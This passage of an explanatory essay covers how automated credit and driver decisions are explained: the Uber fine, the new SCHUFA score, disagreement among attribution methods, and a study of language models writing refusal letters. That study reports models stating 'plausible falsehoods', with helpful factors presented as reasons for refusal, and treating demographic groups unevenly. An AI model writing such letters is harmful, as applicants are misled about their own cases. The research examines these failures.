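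The authority also found that Uber had not properly informed drivers about these decisions. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) reports that drivers did not know that machines had made the decisions, which kept them from contesting the outcome. On PPC Land's reading in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), a message that an account is closed does not meet the duty to inform. The ruling offers little help in choosing between kinds of explanation, because Uber had not even told drivers that the decisions were automated. At least for ratings, an explanation would have posed little technical difficulty. The software acted when a driver's rating fell below a threshold, so Uber could have told each driver the rating that would have kept the account open.

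Uber is appealing. A spokesperson called the fine disproportionate and said the company's policies include human reviews, as Sterling reported in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The law may also change, as the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to turn Article 22 from an individual right into a set of conditions under which companies may make automated decisions.

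### A score that people can add up

All these rules assume that a company has a model and must then explain it. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that for important decisions, companies should use models that people can understand directly. An explanation that matches a complex model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and if it matched perfectly, it could replace the model. Rudin also disputed that a readable model has to be less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful factors, simple models often predict about as well as complicated ones, and when many models perform almost equally well, at least one is likely to be readable.

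On 17 March 2026 SCHUFA put the argument to a large practical test by replacing a score that drew on about 250 attributes with one that uses twelve criteria and runs from 0 to 999 points. *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that consumers can see their points in a free account and calculate the score themselves. Mondaq gives the points for the most heavily weighted criterion, missed payments and other payment problems.

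| Payment problems in the record | Points |
|---|---|
| None | 264 |
| Settled two years ago | 152 |
| Settled one year ago | 135 |
| Just settled | 100 |
| Not yet settled | No score |

Someone who has just settled a debt can see from the table that the problem takes 164 points off their score and that they will regain 35 after a year. These figures are both an attribution and a counterfactual, because each criterion has its own points and its share of the score therefore equals the effect of changing it. There is no need to pick a reference, draw random samples or choose between two values, as there was with 2 and 4 for utilisation in the loan model. The CJEU's objection to complex formulas would be hard to apply to a table like this, and the Dutch authority counts small models of this kind as easy to explain. The person still has to work out how an action will change their record, since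 opening a credit card, for example, might affect several criteria.

The trial provides less evidence about accuracy. SCHUFA was under pressure from the courts when it agreed to give up more than 200 attributes, so its decision doesn't show that they were useless. A proper test would apply both scores to the same people and compare how well each predicted who later failed to pay. If the twelve criteria do worse, some reliable borrowers will be denied loans they would have received under the old score, and a clear explanation of their points will do little to make up for that. There is reason to expect some loss of accuracy, because a sum of points leaves out interactions that large collections of decision trees can pick up.

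However, Nair and colleagues constrained their credit model to respond to late payments and inquiries in a sensible direction, and its predictions were no worse. This constraint is a smaller change than cutting a model to twelve criteria, but the result supports Rudin's more modest demand that companies look for a readable model before settling for an opaque one.

Even a fully readable score leaves much unexplained. The table shows that a recently settled problem lowers the score by 164 points, but not why the deduction is 164 rather than 100. Publishing a score also doesn't guarantee that people will understand what is in it. Mondaq lists the consumer's age among the twelve criteria, but according to the consumer guide Biallo (2026), SCHUFA says that age plays no part. By June 2026, vzbv had published a report on complaints about the new score's transparency, *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026).

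Many people may never look at their data. Fiedler uses figures from the comparison site Verivox to argue that the main problem is lack of engagement, since few consumers used the free access they already had. But the data used to come by post, and more people may look at it in an app.

The points also cover only SCHUFA's own calculation. A bank may factor in the applicant's income and its own records, and it sets its own cutoff. Since 2026, consumers and lenders have seen the same score, but a borrower who has all twelve numbers still has to ask the bank what total would have been enough.

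## Explanations chosen by the party that made the decision

A bank that refuses a borrower usually also writes the explanation. It picks the method, the reference and the wording, and it knows the borrower may use the explanation to complain or sue. Bordt, Finck and colleagues call this an adversarial context in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022). In a cooperative context, such as a team looking for faults in its own model, everyone wants the explanation to be informative, but a lender whose applicant suspects discrimination is better off with an explanation the applicant can't dispute.

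Bordt and colleagues point out that people learn to trust a human expert by testing the expert's explanations over time, so an expert who misleads them eventually loses their trust. A refused applicant often gets a single letter and has no way to test it.

### How often the methods disagree

The conflict of interest can do harm because reasonable methods can give different explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) found in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that methods often differ. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. Nearly all thought that the sizes of attributions were not comparable across methods, so they compared the top factors, their order and their signs. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy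 count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. The simplest compares the k highest-ranked factors in two explanations:

feature agreement = (number of factors in both top-k lists) / k

In the loan model, delinquency and inquiries have the two largest Shapley values, while short history and high utilisation have the two largest gradients. The two pairs have no factor in common, so feature agreement for the top two is 0. Rank agreement counts a shared factor only if it has the same position in both lists. Rank correlation compares the whole order and ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. It is −0.78 for these two explanations.

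They then applied six attribution methods, including the gradient, LIME, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, to models trained on four datasets. One dataset described 4,937 US defendants by seven factors each. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for at least some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German credit data, which has 20 factors. On news articles, where each word is a factor, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. Sampling error explains little of the disagreement, because the researchers used enough samples for the attributions to stabilize.

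Feature agreement was higher on the defendants' records, but partly because any two lists of five factors chosen from seven must share at least three, so the measure cannot fall below 0.6.

The gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the input, but both disagreed strongly with Integrated Gradients. The first two measure rates of change, while Integrated Gradients divides up a difference in scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that it would be strange if such methods agreed. It advises analysts to check that both methods explain the same output, use the same factors and treat absent factors the same way before drawing conclusions from a disagreement. This is mathematically right, but a lender can still choose which quantity to report, and Bordt and colleagues give that answer to readers who think their own comparison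 of methods is unfair.

Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry, to compare pairs of explanations for the same defendant and say which they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose SHAP 66.7% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third were that one explanation better matched their intuition. Someone who chooses by intuition selects the more plausible explanation, which may not be the more faithful one.

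Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of practitioners either used arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know how to resolve disagreements between explanations. That figure is based on only 14 people who had encountered such disagreements at work. Seven of them had a personal rule, five had no method, and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

Later work on credit found that explanation methods agreed more on which factors matter than on their order. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten factors. The rank correlation among those eight was 0.43, which could easily be due to chance with so few factors. LIME's top factor, owning a home, ranked eleventh in SHAP. A US notice rarely gives more than four reasons, so the order determines which ones the applicant sees.

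How a lender prepares its data can also change an explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) kept a model fixed and grouped people's ages into ranges. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people. But depending on the test, between 45% and 94% of people had a large change in a SHAP attribution while their predicted class stayed the same.

Agreement between explanation methods would not prove that they are faithful. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes a way to train models so that these methods agree about them, so the developer can adjust how much the methods disagree.

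### Why the provider's choice is hard to contest

Bordt and colleagues argue that an explanation helps someone contest a decision only if it is true, and that a complicated model has no single true reason to check the explanation against. The provider can therefore choose among many defensible explanations. Experiments by Bordt and colleagues show how much each choice can matter.

| Provider's choice | Result in Bordt and colleagues |
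|---|---|
| Which counterfactual to report | For one common type of model, each person in a German credit dataset had more than 100 |
| Which model to use | Two models agreed on 94% of predictions about diabetes, but their SHAP explanations could differ even where they agreed |
| Which reference data to use | In an artificial example, comparing a person with their own group instead of everyone moved almost the whole attribution to another factor |

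The provider can choose between explanations without saying anything false. In the loan model, one reasonable reference produces a notice that names delinquency and inquiries, and another produces a notice that names short history and high utilisation. An applicant who receives one notice never learns that the lender could have sent the other. Researchers have also shown that a provider can deliberately make an explanation look innocuous.

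The argument is weaker for individual counterfactuals. There may be no single true reason for a refusal, but "an income of £45,000 would have led to approval" is either true or false, and running the model once shows which. The provider's discretion lies in choosing which true statements to send.

The law could specify the method, the reference and the settings in advance, so that a lender could no longer compare several explanations of a refusal and send the safest one. US rules don't go this far, because they let a lender use any method whose results are substantially similar to those of either official example.

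Even a strict rule would leave the lender free to choose its model. In Bordt and colleagues' German credit test, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another that had made the same decision. If both models predict well, an examiner would struggle to show that the lender picked the wrong one. This freedom is probably less dangerous than the freedom to choose an explanation for each applicant. The model also determines how much money the lender loses on bad loans, so few lenders would choose one for the explanations it produces.

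A rule could also standardise the wrong method. If it required Shapley values measured against an applicant with none of the four problems, every lender using the loan model would send the notice that omits short history and high utilisation. A regulator would have to justify the rule by the purpose of the notice, as Shanklin and colleagues ask developers and auditors to do for their tests. A rule that required lenders to correct each factor in turn and report the resulting decision would give them less freedom to choose an explanation, though it would miss penalties that either of two problems can trigger on its own.

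The other remedy is to give outsiders access to the model, and Bordt and colleagues consider two levels of access. With query access, an examiner can submit any record and receive the decision and its explanation, but cannot see the code or training data. With full access, the examiner sees those too. Query access is enough to check whether explanations match the model's behaviour, but Bordt and colleagues argue that it also makes the explanations useless, because the examiner can look for discrimination directly by submitting records of their own choosing. With full access, the examiner can confirm that the explanation software works properly, but can't establish which of several defensible explanations is correct.

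They are right when an examiner wants to know whether a lender discriminates. But no examiner will study every refusal, and most applicants will have only the letter. Outside access makes the letter more valuable to them, because a lender that expects someone to test its statements has a reason not to make false ones.

### What explanations do to the people who receive them

An organisation may want to explain its decisions even when no law requires it, because explanations seem to make people less likely to object. In a 2026 study, researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine receiving an unfavourable court decision made with the help of AI. One group got no explanation. Another read how the AI worked, and a third read how it had reached its recommendation. The press release, UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted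 court decisions*, gives these averages on seven-point scales:

| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust (confidence that the process is reliable) | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Affective trust (emotional confidence in the process) | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached the recommendation) |

People who received an explanation still leaned slightly towards appealing, since both averages are above the midpoint of 4. The researchers found that explanations raised trust mainly by making people feel respected by the court. This feeling accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust.

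The press release describes no comparison between faithful and unfaithful explanations, so the results do not show whether people would have trusted an unfaithful one less. They might not have, because an unfaithful explanation can be just as respectful as a faithful one. The results also do not show whether the drop in intended appeals is good. Fewer appeals save time and money when the decision is right, but they make a wrong decision more likely to stand. To find out, researchers would have to vary both the correctness of the decision and the faithfulness of the explanation, and compare how often people appeal.

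People who imagine losing a case may also behave differently from people who have lost one. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of evaluations of AI in the justice system, found no study of the effects on people whose cases were decided, or even prioritised, with the help of AI in the UK justice system.

Other research also measures recipients' impressions. Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022) gave people different kinds of information about an automated decision system and asked whether they found the information adequate and the system trustworthy. These questions are worthwhile, but an organisation that judged its letters only by such ratings would have reason to make them plausible, not necessarily faithful.

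There is some evidence that explanations can make it harder for people to notice wrong decisions. Krishna and colleagues cite experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who found that supposedly interpretable models can make people worse at detecting and correcting a model's mistakes. This could happen even with readable scores like SCHUFA's, because someone who can follow the whole calculation may still overlook an odd result. In Hong and Roth's small study of GPT-4, explanations also raised people's confidence much more clearly than their accuracy.

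### When a language model writes the letter

Few applicants can interpret a list of SHAP values, so some organisations use a language model to turn it into a readable letter. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) tested whether such letters are accurate and treat social groups alike.

The researchers used four datasets, on German borrowers, Saudi employees, Portuguese school students and US law students. For each dataset, they trained a model to predict an unfavourable outcome, such as default or failing the bar exam, without giving it protected attributes such as sex, age, race or health. They then selected 100 people with an unfavourable prediction from each dataset. They gave five language models each person's record, the three factors with the largest SHAP values, and typical values among accepted people. Each language model wrote an explanation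 of up to 250 words for each person.

One letter told a loan applicant that the length of the loan was the strongest factor against them. The loan was for 48 months, compared with an average of about 18 among approved applicants. The explanation is easy to read, but it could lead the applicant to ask for a shorter loan, which might not have been enough because the predicted risk was 70% and the cutoff was 25%. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that an attribution doesn't necessarily show even whether changing an input will raise or lower the prediction.

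Van den Bulck and colleagues call a letter faithful if it agrees with the SHAP values and the record, so even a perfect result would not show that the letter is counterfactually faithful. The table gives average accuracy across the four datasets when the language models could see the protected attributes.

| Language model | Person's values stated correctly | Direction of influence correct | Order of importance correct |
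|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

In 86% of the errors about direction, the letter presented a factor that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision. In the German data, for example, having no checking account lowered the predicted risk, but GPT-4o-mini never described this correctly. The researchers call such statements "plausible falsehoods". Some letters also misstated the facts. GPT-4o-mini wrote that employees with outside job offers had received few, and two of the other models wrote that students who had never failed a class had had difficulties in the past.

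These errors affected some groups more than others. In the Saudi data, having one to five years of experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o-mini reversed this in 37 of 39 letters. Because 53% of women had that much experience, compared with 26% of men, the direction of the most important factor was correct for only 37% of women but 70% of men. The model made a similar error for younger employees, and relabelling them as older without changing the rest of their records made almost no difference. The errors came from the rest of the record, so hiding the person's sex or age would not prevent them.

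Other differences did come from the demographic labels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 told 38% of non-white law school applicants, and 12% of white ones, that race and gender had played no part in the decision. Relabelling the non-white applicants as white reduced their figure to 10%. The statement was true, but it took up space, and letters that contained it mentioned 10.7% of the factors outside the top three, compared with 23.6% for letters without it. Non-white applicants therefore tended to learn less about their own cases. GPT-4.1 wrote less positively to boys than to girls about their schoolwork, and relabelling girls as boys made their letters correspondingly less positive.

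Withholding protected attributes removed most of the differences caused by labels, and the more accurate language models avoided the uneven errors. Only the two most expensive models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, showed no significant difference between groups when they couldn't see the attributes, and with 100 people per dataset, the study could have missed small ones. It also used only one prompt. A lender that runs a small language model on its own computers to protect applicants' data may therefore send applicants less accurate letters. Van den Bulck and colleagues expect accuracy to keep improving, but differences in tone and content appeared even in the best models they tested.

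### Checks that do not rely on the provider's word

A lender could ask the language model to review its letters before sending them, but a review that never runs the decision model is unlikely to find a false claim. When Kim and colleagues replaced the tests in their system for explaining a game-playing program with an instruction to reflect on the draft, the share of correct predictions fell from 46% to 18%. If no test settles a claim, the full system leaves it out or presents it as uncertain.

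An outside examiner could test a lender's notices by correcting the stated factors in each applicant's record and running it through the lender's model again. The examiner should also try changes that the notice doesn't mention, because a notice can be selective even when everything in it is true. For the notice that names delinquency and inquiries, only these extra runs would reveal the two corrections, either of which alone would lead to approval. Across many notices, the examiner could report how often correcting the stated factors changes the decision and compare the results for men and women.

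The examiner can do all of this without the lender's code, but needs a list of the model's inputs and permission to submit invented records. The queries must run on the version of the model that made the decision, with the cutoff in force at the time, so the lender would have to keep old versions. If the lender runs the queries itself, the examiner could mix in records of past applicants whose decisions are documented and check that the answers match. If a language model wrote the letters, the examiner also needs access to that model and its prompt to regenerate a letter with only the person's sex or race changed.

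An applicant can rarely do any of this alone. European law entitles people to information about a decision but doesn't let them rerun it, and applying again with a changed record takes time and may add an inquiry to that record. Bordt and colleagues mention a more limited option, in which many people pool the decisions and explanations they received. This could reveal that similar applicants were given different reasons, but the group could compare only its members' records. If two members differ in several factors, nobody can tell from their records which one changed the result.

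Regulators and courts are in a better position, because they can demand access and choose the records themselves. A lender could also hire an auditor voluntarily, but if it selected both the auditor and the letters to test, it would have much the same discretion as before. Someone independent should therefore choose at least the letters.
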